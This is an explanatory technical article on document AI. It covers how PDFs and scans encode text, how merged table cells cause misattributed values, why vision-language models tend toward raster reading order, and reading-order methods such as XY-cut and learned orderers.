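# Reading order and table parsing in document AI, and why merged cells and non-linear layouts cause extraction errors

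## How a page becomes text, and what is lost on the way

Document parsing converts a page image or a PDF into ordered, structured text that software can use. The output is usually Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and simple tables, or HTML, the markup language of web pages. Search tools, databases and language models then work from that text, often without the page itself, so a parsing error can carry through to their results. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of parsing systems, points out that one altered figure in a financial table can cause a false statement in a model's answer.

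A parser can read every word and digit on a page correctly and still put some of them in the wrong order or under the wrong heading. These errors are harder to notice than misread characters because nothing in the output looks damaged. They happen because much of a page's meaning depends on position. Reading order, the sequence in which a person would read the parts of a page, depends on columns, boxes and white space. The meaning of a number in a table depends on the headers above it and beside it. Most document files don't record reading order or the links between numbers and their headers in a form that software can rely on.

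### What a scan and a PDF contain

A scan is an image that records the colour of each point on the page but no letters. Software has to recover the text by optical character recognition (OCR), which turns shapes in an image into characters. Some scanners run OCR and lay the result over the image as invisible text, so that a user can select words. Allison (2022), in *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)*, warns that this hidden text may be poor if the scanner was old or the image was bad.

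A PDF can contain pictures of this kind, as well as drawn lines and shapes and electronic text. Adobe developed the format in the 1990s so that a document would look the same on every machine. To serve that purpose, electronic text is stored as runs, each with a starting position on the page, a font and a string of character codes. Allison takes apart a one-page file that shows the words "Hello World!". The H has its own text block, which sets the position, scale and font and gives an exclamation mark as the character code. A separate lookup table maps that code back to H. If the table is missing, the page looks normal on screen but copied text is nonsense. Allison found this problem in a 2002 workshop paper, where OCR on the page image gave far better text than the file's own characters did.

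The page's drawing commands do not link one run of text to the next. A run may hold only part of a word, and the runs can come in any order. Some programs that write PDFs leave out the space characters and start the next word further to the right, so extraction software must work out from the widths of the letters whether a gap is a space. *S2Doc* (2025), a proposal for a new document format, observes that software has to infer even the words of a PDF from the layout. A table is likewise a set of runs at certain coordinates, perhaps with some ruled lines nearby, and the file does not record that the lines and the numbers belong together.

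Extraction software therefore tends to collect all the text runs on a page and sort them by location. This works for a single column of prose, but on a two-column page, Allison notes, it can join a line from the left column to the line beside it in the right column. A footer can land in the middle of a paragraph that continues on the next page, and the numbers in a table can come out in the wrong order or stuck together.

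Tagged PDF is the exception. PDF 1.4 introduced it in 2001, and it has mainly served screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. A tagged file also contains a tree of labelled elements such as headings, paragraphs, lists and tables. Hendall (2026), in *You tagged PDFs for screen readers*, stresses that this tree sets a reading order independent of the order in which the file draws the content. Software obtains the reading order by walking the tree, finishing each branch before it starts the next. For tables, the PDF Association's *Tagged PDF Best Practice Guide* (2023) distinguishes header cells from data cells. A header cell can be marked as governing a row or a column, and a cell that spans several rows or columns can record how many it spans. In Allison's view, the problems of order and structure disappear when an author has added the tags correctly and the software uses them.

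Both conditions often fail. *Dual Lab Launches Quarterly Reports on PDF Accessibility Trends* (Katash, 2026) reports that the tagged share of newly created PDFs on the web passed 50% in July 2025, after rising about 1.5 percentage points a year. Older and official collections can be worse. *PDFs often inaccessible on most visited websites* (accessibilite.public.lu, 2023), a check by a Luxembourg government site, found that 59% of the PDFs had no tags, and 16% of those were scans without OCR.

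The presence of tags is also weak evidence of their quality. *Tagged PDF in the Wild* (Doubrov, 2025) analysed about 15.2 million PDFs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About 12% were scans, with only images on their pages. Roughly half of current PDFs had tags, but only 44% of the tagged files fully obeyed the standard's rules for which elements may sit inside which, or 63% if errors specific to the newest version of the format are ignored. These figures imply that between about a fifth and a third of current PDFs have tags that are even formally valid.

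Doubrov then tested the table tags on 440,000 documents by comparing them with the output of Docling, an AI system that detects tables. Docling confirmed 57% of the tables that the tags marked, and the tags marked 68% of the tables that Docling found. These figures are rough, because people who checked 500 of the tables by hand judged Docling right in 77% of cases and wrong in 13%, and could not decide the rest. Doubrov had also deliberately included documents in which a detector found tables and the tags showed none, so the 68% is not a rate for the whole web. Even so, someone extracting data cannot rely on tags alone to tell whether a table is present. Correct tags can still cause trouble when a table is complicated. A conference poster by the software company axaio (2025) warns that heavy use of merged cells can lead to misalignment.

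### The steps from page to data

When a file has no reliable reading order or structure, software has to reconstruct them from the page's appearance. It draws a box around each text block, table and figure, recognises the characters in each box, and puts the boxes in reading order. For tables, it also identifies the rows, the columns and any cells that span more than one row or column. It then writes everything out as one document. The sequence varies between systems, and some order the regions before recognising their text.

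An error in one part can carry over to the parts that depend on it. If the box around a table cuts off its header row, the software that parses the table can't recover the headers. If the boxes are correct but read in the wrong order, the text within each paragraph is accurate but the page's argument is scrambled.

Early systems gave each part to a separate program. *MDPBench* (2026), a multilingual test of parsers, lists the models such a system may need: some to detect layout, lines of text and formulas; others to recognise text, formulas and tables; and one to predict reading order. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) notes that specialised models let developers tune each task but made the whole system cumbersome.

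Newer systems use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text, for much of this work. They use it in one of two ways. A staged parser first finds and orders the regions of a page and then reads each one. In *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025), a small layout model locates and labels the regions and predicts their order, and then a VLM with 0.9 billion parameters reads the text, tables, formulas and charts inside them. A single model can also do both stages. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) reports that the earlier MinerU2.5 does so with 1.2 billion parameters.

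An end-to-end parser is a single model that writes out the whole page in one pass. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) presents one that converts a page image to Markdown. General-purpose VLMs such as Gemini work the same way when a user uploads a page and asks for its contents. No separate step orders the regions, so the reading order is the order in which the model writes. Models often tend towards raster order, which runs left to right within each row, from the top row to the bottom.

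Developers disagree about whether staged or end-to-end parsers are safer, and they usually favour the design they have built. *Qianfan-OCR* (2026), which introduces an end-to-end model, argues that staged parsers pass errors from one stage to the next and permanently lose visual context when they cut up the page. *PaddleOCR-VL* argues that a model that writes a whole page as one long sequence is more prone to unstable layout and to hallucination (text that is not on the page), especially when the page has several columns.

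Test results do not settle which kind of parser is better. Staged parsers held the top places on OmniDocBench, a widely used benchmark, until OvisOCR2 overtook them in July 2026 with a score of 96.58. In the November 2026 results of Doulcet and colleagues, the best dedicated parser scored 90.1 out of 100 and the best general VLM scored 85.7, but general VLMs had the higher median score on tables. The company that runs this second benchmark also sells the parser that came first.

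### Merged cells and the headers they carry

Both designs have to deal with merged cells, which are table cells that cover more than one row or column. Authors use them mostly in headers, to avoid repeating a word. The three in the table below are "Region", which covers two rows, and "2024" and "2025", which each cover two columns. Markdown can't draw merged cells, so the table repeats the text in every position that the cell covers.

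| Region | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Region** | **Sales** | **Costs** | **Sales** | **Costs** |
| North | 10 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| South | 9 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 23 | 17 |

Written this way, the table shows its grid, which has five rows and five columns if you count as though no cell were merged. The printed version has only three cells in its first row and four in its second, because merged cells take up the remaining positions.

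The link between a value and the row and column headers that give it meaning is called header association. The 12 in the North row means "sales in the North region in 2025", and it takes three headers to establish that. One of them, "2025", is printed once and centred over two columns, so it may not stand directly above the 12 at all. A person sees that the heading stretches across both columns. Software needs an explicit record of how far it stretches, and HTML provides one with two attributes, rowspan and colspan. The two header rows look like this:

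```html
<tr><th rowspan="2">Region</th><th colspan="2">2024</th><th colspan="2">2025</th></tr>
<tr><th>Sales</th><th>Costs</th><th>Sales</th><th>Costs</th></tr>
```

HTML puts each cell into the next free position in its row. "Region" already occupies the first position of the second row, so the first "Sales" goes into the second column, correctly above the 10.

Now suppose a parser reads all the text correctly but drops the rowspan and colspan attributes. Each header then takes up a single position, and the header cells slide left:

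| Region | 2024 | 2025 | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | **Costs** | **Sales** | **Costs** | |
| North | 10 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| South | 9 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 23 | 17 |

In this version, the column headed "2025" and "Sales" is now the third, so anyone who looks up North's sales for 2025 reads 7. The correct answer is 12, and the 7 is North's costs for 2024. Every digit in the table is right, but the headers have moved. Checking the total does not reveal the error, because the numbers in the column stayed together and still add up, with 7 for the North, 6 for the South and a total of 13.

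Losing only one of the attributes causes a different error. If the parser keeps the depth of "Region" but loses the width of the year headers, the third column becomes "2025 Costs" and the last two columns have no year. North's 2025 costs are then read as 7 instead of 8, which is close enough to look plausible. If the parser keeps the widths and loses the depth, the years are correct but "Sales" and "Costs" shift by one column, so North's 2025 sales of 12 appear as costs.

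Text versions of tables often mangle multi-level headers and merged cells, while images preserve them, according to *TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models reason about tables. In that test, GPT-5.4 received the tables as images and answered without first reasoning in writing. It got 81.7% of the questions right on tables with merged cells or layered headers and 73.0% on plain grids. The two groups contained different tables and questions, so the gap does not mean that merged cells help, but the result suggests that a strong model can handle them when it sees the table as an image.

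How serious the left shift looks depends on how the table is scored. The broken table would get a perfect score on a measure that counts correctly transcribed characters. Researchers more often use TEDS, which rates from 0 to 1 how closely the HTML of the output matches that of the correct table. Doulcet and colleagues judge errors by their effect on the reader. They class swapped column headers as a critical error, which must lower the score of an otherwise perfect output by at least ten points out of 100, and they count a value attached to the wrong header as a separate error type.

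## Why models tend to read left to right and top to bottom

A vision-language model turns a two-dimensional page into a sequence twice. It cuts the image into patches and lines them up as input, then writes its answer one token at a time. A preference for a certain order could come from either step, from the computation between them, or from the model's training documents. Researchers have tested some of these explanations in controlled experiments, but few of the experiments used documents.

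### From a page to a line of patches

Most VLMs have two main parts. A vision encoder converts the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A language model, called the decoder, takes in those vectors and the user's text and writes the answer.

The encoder first divides the image into patches, which are small squares of pixels. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's open Gemma 3 models divide an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 64 rows of 64 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. After the encoder processes these 4,096 patches, the model averages the vectors of neighbouring patches to leave 16 rows of 16. The decoder receives these 256 vectors as visual tokens, which represent parts of the image as text tokens represent word fragments. If an A4 page is resized to fill that square, each token covers an area about 13 millimetres wide and 19 high, enough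 for several lines of small print. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL accepts images of different sizes and merges each block of two by two patches into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so a larger image yields more tokens.

The decoder works on a sequence, so the grid of image patches has to be flattened into one. The usual method is raster order, left to right and top to bottom, which Wei, Sun and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek-OCR 2*, criticise as too rigid for complex layouts. Take a page 32 patches wide, with one token per patch, and count rows and columns from zero. The patch in row r and column c then has position 32r + c in the sequence. The patch to its right is 1 step away and the patch below it is 32 steps away, although both touch it on the page. The model in *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), which understands and generates images, uses nearly this layout. It turns a 512 by 512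 image into 32 rows of 32 patches and puts a marker at the end of each row, so the patch below is 33 steps away and the whole image takes 1,056 positions.

In a table, this order can put a number far from its column headers in the sequence, even when they are close to it on the page. Suppose the small sales table from earlier covers this grid, with columns six patches wide and rows two patches high. The row label "North" comes 18 steps before the 12 for North's 2025 sales. The header "Sales", directly above the 12, comes 64 steps before it, and the merged header "2025", which is also needed to interpret the number, comes about 125 steps before it.

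On a two-column page, raster order takes 16 patches from the left column, 16 from the right, then 16 more from the left. A model that wrote out the text in this order would join lines across the gap between the columns. But the decoder can draw on any visual token at each step of writing, so the input order does not determine the output order, and any link between them needs separate evidence.

### Why full attention ignores order

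Encoders and decoders both rely on self-attention, a calculation that updates each token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Write the tokens as the rows of a matrix X, and let A, B and C be matrices that the model learns in training. Full self-attention, in which every token can use every other, is then:

```
Attn(X) = softmax( (XA)(XB)ᵀ / √d ) XC
```

The part inside the softmax is a square table of scores, one for each pair of tokens, and d is a constant that keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1.

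Now shuffle the tokens. A permutation matrix P reorders the rows of X, so the input becomes PX. The table of scores, S, becomes PSPᵀ, which holds the same scores with its rows and columns shuffled in the same way. Because the softmax treats each row separately, the weights become P softmax(S) Pᵀ. Multiplying them by PXC brings Pᵀ and P together, and they cancel. What remains is P softmax(S) XC, or

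```
Attn(PX) = P Attn(X)
```

Shuffling the input tokens to full self-attention doesn't change the result each token gets, only the row it appears in. This property, called permutation equivariance, means that full self-attention has no built-in preference for raster order or any other order.

Kutscher, Chan and colleagues tested this in practice in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025). They trained four kinds of model to classify images, and fed each the patches in six different orders: by row, by column, along a diagonal, in a spiral, in a snake (rows in alternating directions) and along a Hilbert curve, which winds through the grid so that neighbours tend to stay close. The plain vision transformer, which uses full self-attention, had about the same accuracy with every order: 37.5% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and 46.5% on a set of satellite images.

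The other three models save computation by limiting which tokens can exchange information, and their accuracy depended on the order of the patches. Transformer-XL splits the sequence into segments and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Compared with raster order, column order raised its ImageNet accuracy by 1.92 points and a spiral lowered it by 6.43. Longformer, in which most tokens use only a window of nearby ones, gained up to 1.83 points from other orders. Mamba, which scans the sequence in fixed directions, did worse with anything other than rows or columns. The best order also depended on the images, as column order helped Longformer on photographs but hurt it on satellite pictures.

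The experiment shows that raster order has no general advantage, and that order starts to affect accuracy when a design restricts the flow of information between tokens, as the decoder of a VLM usually does. It can't show why a parser writes in a given order, because these models produced one label per image and no text.

### Position codes

Without position information, attention would give equivalent results for a page and a shuffled set of its patches. Designers therefore add position codes that mark where each token belongs. The most common kind in current models is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which treats each vector as a set of arrows and rotates them by angles proportional to the token's position. The attention score between tokens at positions m and n then depends on their contents and the difference n − m.

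A one-dimensional position code numbers each patch by its place in the sequence. On a page 32 patches wide, the neighbour to the right differs by 1 and the neighbour below by 32, so the code keeps the distortion caused by flattening the grid. *Intern Lumina U2* numbers its tokens this way inside the main model. Some designs give visual tokens smaller steps, down to 1/256 of a text token's step, to keep the numbers low on long inputs. *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models* (Huang, Liu et al., 2025) points out that this still ignores the shape of the image. The patch below is still 32 times as far away as the patch to the right.

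A two-dimensional code gives each patch a row number and a column number, and encodes them in different parts of the vector. The neighbour to the right is then one column away, and the neighbour below is one row away. The Qwen models use multimodal RoPE (MRoPE), which adds a third number for time in video. Qwen3-VL uses two-dimensional rotary codes in its encoder and a form of MRoPE in its decoder.

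If one-dimensional position codes caused the preference for reading along rows, two-dimensional codes should weaken it. No experiment has tested this prediction on the order in which a parser writes. The available tests measure accuracy, which often changes little with the choice of code. *2D Rotary Position Embedding for Scene Text Recognition with Transformers* (2026) compared codes in a model that reads text in photographs. Average accuracy was 85.9% with no position code, 86.5% with one-dimensional RoPE and 86.8% with the two-dimensional version. These inputs are short pieces of text, with little layout for a position code to capture.

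In the most informative test on documents, *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (November 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave all patches of an image the same row and column number whenever the decoder compared one patch with another. This made the released Qwen3-VL models much worse at drawing a box around the object that a phrase describes. The share of boxes that overlapped the true one by at least half fell from 82.4% to 18.5% in the model with 2 billion parameters and from 86.1% to 5.3% in the one with 8 billion.

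Those models had learned to depend on the codes, so Liu and colleagues also trained new models of two sizes, with and without the codes, from the same starting point, and most of the loss disappeared. The table shows scores averaged over three training runs on OCRBench (reading text in images), DocVQA (questions about document pages) and InfoVQA (questions about infographics).

| Test | 2B, with codes | 2B, without | 4B, with codes | 4B, without |
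|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | 58.0 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 58.0 |
| DocVQA | 72.1 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 74.1 |
| InfoVQA | 33.1 | 32.0 | 38.1 | 35.6 |

The largest drop, 2.5 points, is on infographics, where layout carries much of the meaning. The encoder in these models kept its own two-dimensional position codes, so the patch vectors could still give the decoder some information about location. The three tests score short answers to questions, so a model could do well on them even if it put the paragraphs of a page in the wrong order.

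Position codes can cause other faults on documents. Huang and colleagues found that in models with MRoPE, attention tends to collect at the top-left corner of an image, whatever is there. They compare this to the way language models give extra attention to the first words of a text. Some other designs centre the image's coordinates on those of the text, so on a large document page some patches get the same position numbers as the words the model is about to write. Huang and colleagues blame this overlap for cases in which a model repeated text endlessly. The pull towards the top left is consistent with starting to read there, but neither fault amounts to reading in raster order.

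### The causal mask

A language model learns to predict the next word, so during training a causal mask lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. VLMs built on language models often apply the same mask to images. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) objects that image patches have no natural order in time. When patches are ordered left to right and top to bottom, the mask lets the top-left patch use no other patch, while the bottom-right patch can use all of them.

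*From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026) measures what the top-left patches lose under the causal mask. The study trained pairs of otherwise identical VLMs, one with the mask and one in which image tokens could attend to each other in both directions. It tested how well a simple classifier could name the object in each patch from the decoder's internal vectors. For the first patch, accuracy was 14.35 points higher without the mask. The gap shrank quickly over the next patches, and most of the image was hardly affected. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, removing the mask from image tokens raised the score from 46.9 to 47.0 with one vision encoder and from 50.2 to 53.6 with another.

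The mask may also affect how well a model uses different parts of an image. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) arranged nine pictures in a three-by-three grid and asked models whether any of them matched a caption. They moved the matching picture through all nine positions for 10,000 captions. Depending on the position, accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 77.8% for LLaVA-v1.6 and from 68.0% to 76.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The vision encoder's output matched the caption about equally well in every position, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences to the decoder and its mask. They consider rotary codes an unlikely cause because accuracy did not follow the distance between the picture and the text.

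Zhu and colleagues inferred the role of the mask without changing it. Their remedy, which mixes an average of the whole image into each token, made accuracy more even for most models. But the matching picture was always present, so a model that answered "yes" more often would also have scored higher. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers more direct evidence, because it reports more balanced accuracy across image positions after changing the mask between several separate images. Those were whole images in a row, though, not regions of one page.

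Some models don't have this restriction. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, inspected the code of two model families and found that Qwen3-VL applies the causal mask to image tokens, while Gemma 3 lets the tokens of an image use each other in both directions. In one of the few 2026 tests that change the order of image tokens, they gave each model the image and question twice, so that every patch in the second copy could draw on the complete first copy. The second copy came in raster order, in reverse, or at random with each patch keeping its true row and column numbers. On NaturalBench, a set of questions about photographs, Qwen3-VL scored 0.374, 0.374 and 0.380, respectively, and Gemma 3 scored 0.255, 0.252 and 0.249. The order of the second copy made almost no difference, but the first copy was always in raster order, and the test involved no document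 pages.

The mask is therefore a proven cause of unevenness across an image, at least for the first few patches. But it does not explain well why a model starts writing at the top left, because the patches there have the least context.

### The order of the training text

A parser learns from page images paired with transcripts, and each transcript puts the page's text in a particular order. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's team collected 3 million PDFs from the web and 4 million internal documents. A layout model predicted the reading order and drew boxes around the regions, another VLM transcribed each region, and software combined the results. The transcripts therefore follow the layout model's predicted order, including its mistakes. Training rewards the new model for reproducing that order, which is the most direct way it could learn a reading habit. Most pages in English start at the top left,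 and a model trained on many of them would learn to start there too. None of the experiments described here has tested this by training the same model on the same pages with the transcripts reordered.

*MinerU-Diffusion* (2026) instead shuffled some of the words in 112 English document images and produced new images with the same formatting. Parsers that write one token after another got sharply worse as the share of shuffled words grew. A parser that uses diffusion, a method that fills in and refines many parts of the text together, did not show this dependence. By contrast, in a similar test on Greek and Arabic, *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) found that changing the word order, even reversing it completely, had only small effects, which were statistically significant for three of five VLMs in Greek and one of five in Arabic. Scrambling the letters inside words did far more damage.

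The two tests used different languages and models and had results of different sizes, but both show that some parsers rely on what usually comes next in a text. In both, the correct transcript still followed the printed lines, so the errors were in the words, not the reading order. Expecting plausible sentences could even work against raster order, because the plausible continuation of a line in the left column is the next line of that column, and jumping to the right column would break the sentence.

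All of these parsers also have to output their text as a sequence. A page with two independent boxes side by side has no single correct order, but the output must put one of them first. This explains why a model needs some order, but not why that order should be left to right.

### Which picture models describe first

Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested the preference for the left directly in *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*. They made 50 images, each with two pictures of simple objects side by side, then added a horizontally flipped copy of each, for 100 images in total. Without the flipped copies, a model might mention the left picture first only because it was more striking.

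With the instruction "Describe the image", Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left picture first in 97% of cases. So did AIN, a model fine-tuned on Arabic, which people read from right to left. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the reading direction of the language is not the main cause. They also checked the annotator instructions for two large training sets, PixMo and Visual Genome, and found no rule to begin on the left.

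In a second experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues asked seven models to describe the image once from left to right and once from right to left, then subtracted the length of the second answer from the length of the first. The table gives the average difference in characters, and a positive number means the left-to-right answer was longer. The last column shows results for dense screenshots of websites and apps, such as a news page and an email inbox.

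| Model | Pairs of objects | Pairs of screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | +472.8 | +30.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | +393.5 | +114.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +81.1 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +54.3 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +43.0 | −33.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +14.0 | +45.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | +3.3 | −179.7 |

On objects, the two InternVL models wrote far more when going from left to right, while GPT-5 Nano was almost balanced. Asking for the answer in a fixed format, with labelled fields for the left and right images, cut InternVL2's difference in length between the two orders from 472.8 characters to 33.8. On screenshots, several models shifted toward longer answers when going from right to left. GPT-5 Nano's right-to-left answers were longer by more than 60 characters in 67% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B looked balanced on this measure, but it usually started with the left screenshot even when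 told to go from right to left. This failure may matter more for data extraction than the average differences in length, because an instruction about order may have no effect.

These experiments are small and do not measure extraction. The 97% figure comes from two models and 100 images. The order and length of a description do not show whether a model would copy a table correctly, and a longer answer does not necessarily say more about the left-hand picture. The screenshot test used only 10 screenshots in 45 combinations, without flipped copies, so the content on the right may have caused some of the shift. AIN is weak evidence against the influence of language, since its developers fine-tuned an existing model that may have kept a left-first habit from its earlier training. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people may describe images from left to right without being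 told to, which would put the habit into the training data.

They suggest that the cause lies in the architecture, perhaps in the position codes or in how the encoder handles patches. They reached this explanation by ruling out other causes and did not test it. For position codes, they cite an earlier version of the work by Zhu and colleagues, whose February 2026 revision attributes the effect to the causal mask instead. Their result is also hard to reconcile with one-dimensional codes as the cause, because Qwen2.5-VL still began on the left even though it uses MRoPE, which numbers rows and columns separately. However, Huang and colleagues note that MRoPE encodes height and width at different frequencies, so attention fades with distance at different rates in each direction. Raster order alone can't explain the left-first result either, because it alternates between strips of the left and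 right pictures when they are side by side.

### What remains conjecture

Experimenters have varied the position codes and the causal mask and found that both affect accuracy. Trained models depend on position codes to locate things, and the causal mask weakens the first patches of an image. No one has shown that either makes a model write from left to right and top to bottom. The order of the training text is the most likely cause, partly because it is the only one of the three that directly rewards a particular output order, but this conclusion comes from reasoning, not experiments.

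An experiment could separate these causes by training copies of one parser on the same pages, changing only the patch order, the position codes, the mask or the order of the transcripts, and then counting how often each copy put the blocks of a new page in the wrong order. In the 2026 tests, Liu and colleagues varied the position codes and scored answers about documents, and Abhinandan and colleagues varied the token order and scored answers about photographs. Neither group measured the order of a transcript.

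## Put the parts of the page in order

Whatever makes a model read along rows, the damage is easy to see on a page with two columns of three blocks each:

```
L1   R1
L2   R2
L3   R3
```

If an article runs down the left column and continues at the top of the right one, a person reads its blocks in the order L1 L2 L3 R1 R2 R3. Raster order gives L1 R1 L2 R2 L3 R3, which gets all five transitions between blocks wrong.

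A staged parser can avoid this by ordering the blocks before it reads them. The simplest ordering methods use only the positions of the blocks. Others learn from pages whose order is known, or check whether the text in one block leads on to the text in another.

### Cutting along the white space

XY-cut (Nagy and Seth, 1984) is the classic method that uses positions alone. It looks for a strip of white space that runs the full width or height of the page, cuts there, and repeats the search on each piece. Hakim, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reading Order Inference for Complex Document Layouts* that it cuts only where the strip is wider than a preset threshold.

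Suppose the six blocks sit on an A4 page. The left column runs from 10 to 95 mm from the left edge and the right column from 115 to 200 mm. Each column has three blocks, which run from 20 to 90 mm, 100 to 170 mm and 180 to 250 mm from the top. The threshold is 5 mm, and the algorithm tries horizontal cuts first.

1. Mark every height at which any block appears. This leaves blank strips at 90–100 mm and 170–180 mm.
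2. Both strips are 10 mm deep, so cut along them. The page falls into three bands, which hold L1 and R1, L2 and R2, and L3 and R3.
3. In each band, mark every horizontal position that a block covers. This leaves a blank strip at 95–115 mm, so cut between the columns.
4. Read the bands from the top down, and each band from left to right. The output is L1 R1 L2 R2 L3 R3.

The error occurs because the gaps in the two columns happen to line up. If the blocks in the right column ran from 20 to 60 mm, 70 to 200 mm and 210 to 250 mm, no height would be blank in both columns. The first cut would then fall between the columns, and the order would be right. Raising the threshold to 15 mm also works on the original page, because it rules out the 10 mm strips and keeps the 20 mm gap between the columns. Trying vertical cuts first also works there, but it fails on a page where L1 and R1 hold one short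 article and the four blocks beneath them hold another, because the left half of the second article then lands in the middle of the first.

XY-cut also fails when something bridges the gap between the columns, such as a banner or a note that wraps around the main text. Hakim and colleagues tested it on historical page layouts, giving it the correct position of every line. It found the right next line every time on four pages with clean columns, but for only 49.7% of lines on four pages where commentary surrounds a central text. On modern multi-column English pages from OmniDocBench, given the correct block positions, XY-cut got 96.2% of the links right in newspapers and 42.2% in exam papers.

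### The same boxes can hold a table

The correct order changes if the same blocks hold the small sales table, with "North", "South" and "Total" on the left and their 2024 sales of 10, 9 and 19 on the right. Reading across the rows (L1 R1 L2 R2 L3 R3), which was wrong for the article, now gives "North 10 South 9 Total 19". Reading down the columns gives "North South Total 10 9 19", which separates the labels from their values.

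A method that receives only coordinates gets the same input for both pages, so it has to return the same order for both and will be wrong on one of them, however much it is trained. Table cells tend to be smaller than paragraphs, so such a method can often get the order right from size. To be more reliable, it needs other evidence, such as the words, the ruled lines in the image, or a label that marks the area as a table. Staged parsers usually rely on the label. Their layout model marks the whole table as one region, and a separate step reads the cells. If the layout model misses a table that has no ruled lines, the table's cells enter the page order as if they were paragraphs.

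### Learning the order from examples

LayoutReader, released in 2021, treats ordering as a translation problem. It takes the boxes around the words on a page, with or without the words themselves, and outputs them in reading order. Its training set, ReadingBank, has 500,000 pages made from Word files, whose internal code records the order of the words.

LayoutReader does badly when its inputs are not single words. When Hakim and colleagues gave it whole lines from the historical pages, it found the right next line 22.5% of the time. With paragraph-sized blocks from OmniDocBench, the figure was 24.6%, and even on academic papers, which should resemble its training pages, it was 37.2%. Hakim and colleagues attribute these results to the model having been trained on words rather than larger units.

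An experiment in *FocalOrder* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It tested LayoutReader on OmniDocBench using edit distance, which is roughly the share of the sequence that would have to change to make it correct. Retraining the model cut its edit distance on English pages from 0.246 to 0.119, and adding a label for each block, such as "title" or "table", cut it further to 0.078. Learning a sequence therefore seems sound if the training pages and the real input use the same units.

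FocalOrder, the finished system, addresses another weakness, which is ordering errors in the middle of the sequence. Liu and colleagues found that LayoutReader, PaddleOCR-VL and MinerU2.5 all make most of their ordering errors there. Titles come first and references last on most pages, so the ends are easy to learn. In the middle, the next block is less often the nearest one, as with the jump from L3 to R1. Standard training gives each step equal weight, and Liu and colleagues argue that the many easy steps outweigh the hard ones.

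Their remedy divides each sequence into ten parts and keeps a running average of the model's error in each. Parts with above-average error then count for more in training. The weight settled at 0.32 for the first tenth and reached 1.61 near the middle. A second training objective compares whole sequences and rewards the better ones, with larger rewards for hard pages. The error rate in the middle of the sequence, from 20% to 80% of the way through, fell from 25.99% to 10.28%.

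FocalOrder's gain over other recent systems is small. On the first version of OmniDocBench, it had an edit distance of 0.038 on English pages, against 0.045 for PaddleOCR-VL and MinerU2.5. On the larger version 1.5 it scored 0.044, level with MinerU2.5 and just behind PaddleOCR-VL at 0.043. FocalOrder can't recover a block that the layout model missed or cut in the wrong place.

PaddleOCR-VL orders the blocks on a page with a pointer network, according to Liu and colleagues. This kind of network chooses only from the items it receives, so it can put blocks in the wrong order but can't invent one. Liu and colleagues add that separating ordering from text recognition makes the system more stable.

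### When more than one order is right

All these methods output a single sequence, but people don't always read that way. *DocTrack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tracked the eyes of five students as they read forms, shipping documents and infographics. The students read some documents in the familiar zigzag, left to right and down. On tables and structured forms, they tended to finish one area before moving to the next, and on charts they looked back and forth between the picture and its labels. No single pattern accounted for more than about two fifths of the documents.

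*Modeling Layout Reading Order as Ordering Relations for Visually-rich Document Understanding* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the sequence with a set of links. A link from one block to another means a person may read the second immediately after the first. A block can link to several others or to none, but the links can't form a loop.

On the six-block page, an article that fills both columns has the links L1→L2→L3→R1→R2→R3. If the right column is an independent sidebar, the link L3→R1 disappears, leaving two chains, and either can correctly be read first. In the table version, "North" links to "10" on its right and to "South" below it, so the links allow reading across or down.

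Their model uses LayoutLMv3, which encodes words together with their positions, to turn each block into a vector h. It then scores every ordered pair of blocks:

```
score(i, j) = (A hᵢ + a) · (B hⱼ + b)
```

Here A, B, a and b are values learned in training. The model links i to j whenever the score is above zero. Because it classifies each pair separately, the links need not form a single sequence. This makes the set of possible answers much larger. Six blocks allow 720 sequences but 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, sets of links.

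Zhang and colleagues tested this on 199 scanned forms, on which two experts had marked 10,967 links. The model scored an F1 of 82.38 for links between text segments (F1 combines the share of predicted links that are right with the share of true links found). LayoutReader scored 9.44, partly because a single chain can't contain all the marked links. The two experts agreed at 99.28, so the marking was consistent.

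Links also help programs that extract data from forms. When Zhang and colleagues gave a small LayoutLMv3 model the experts' links, its score for pairing questions with their answers rose from 67.47 to 73.64. On an older labelling of the same forms, links predicted by their own model raised the score from 69.80 to 71.69. But a parser that writes Markdown still has to choose one of the valid orders.

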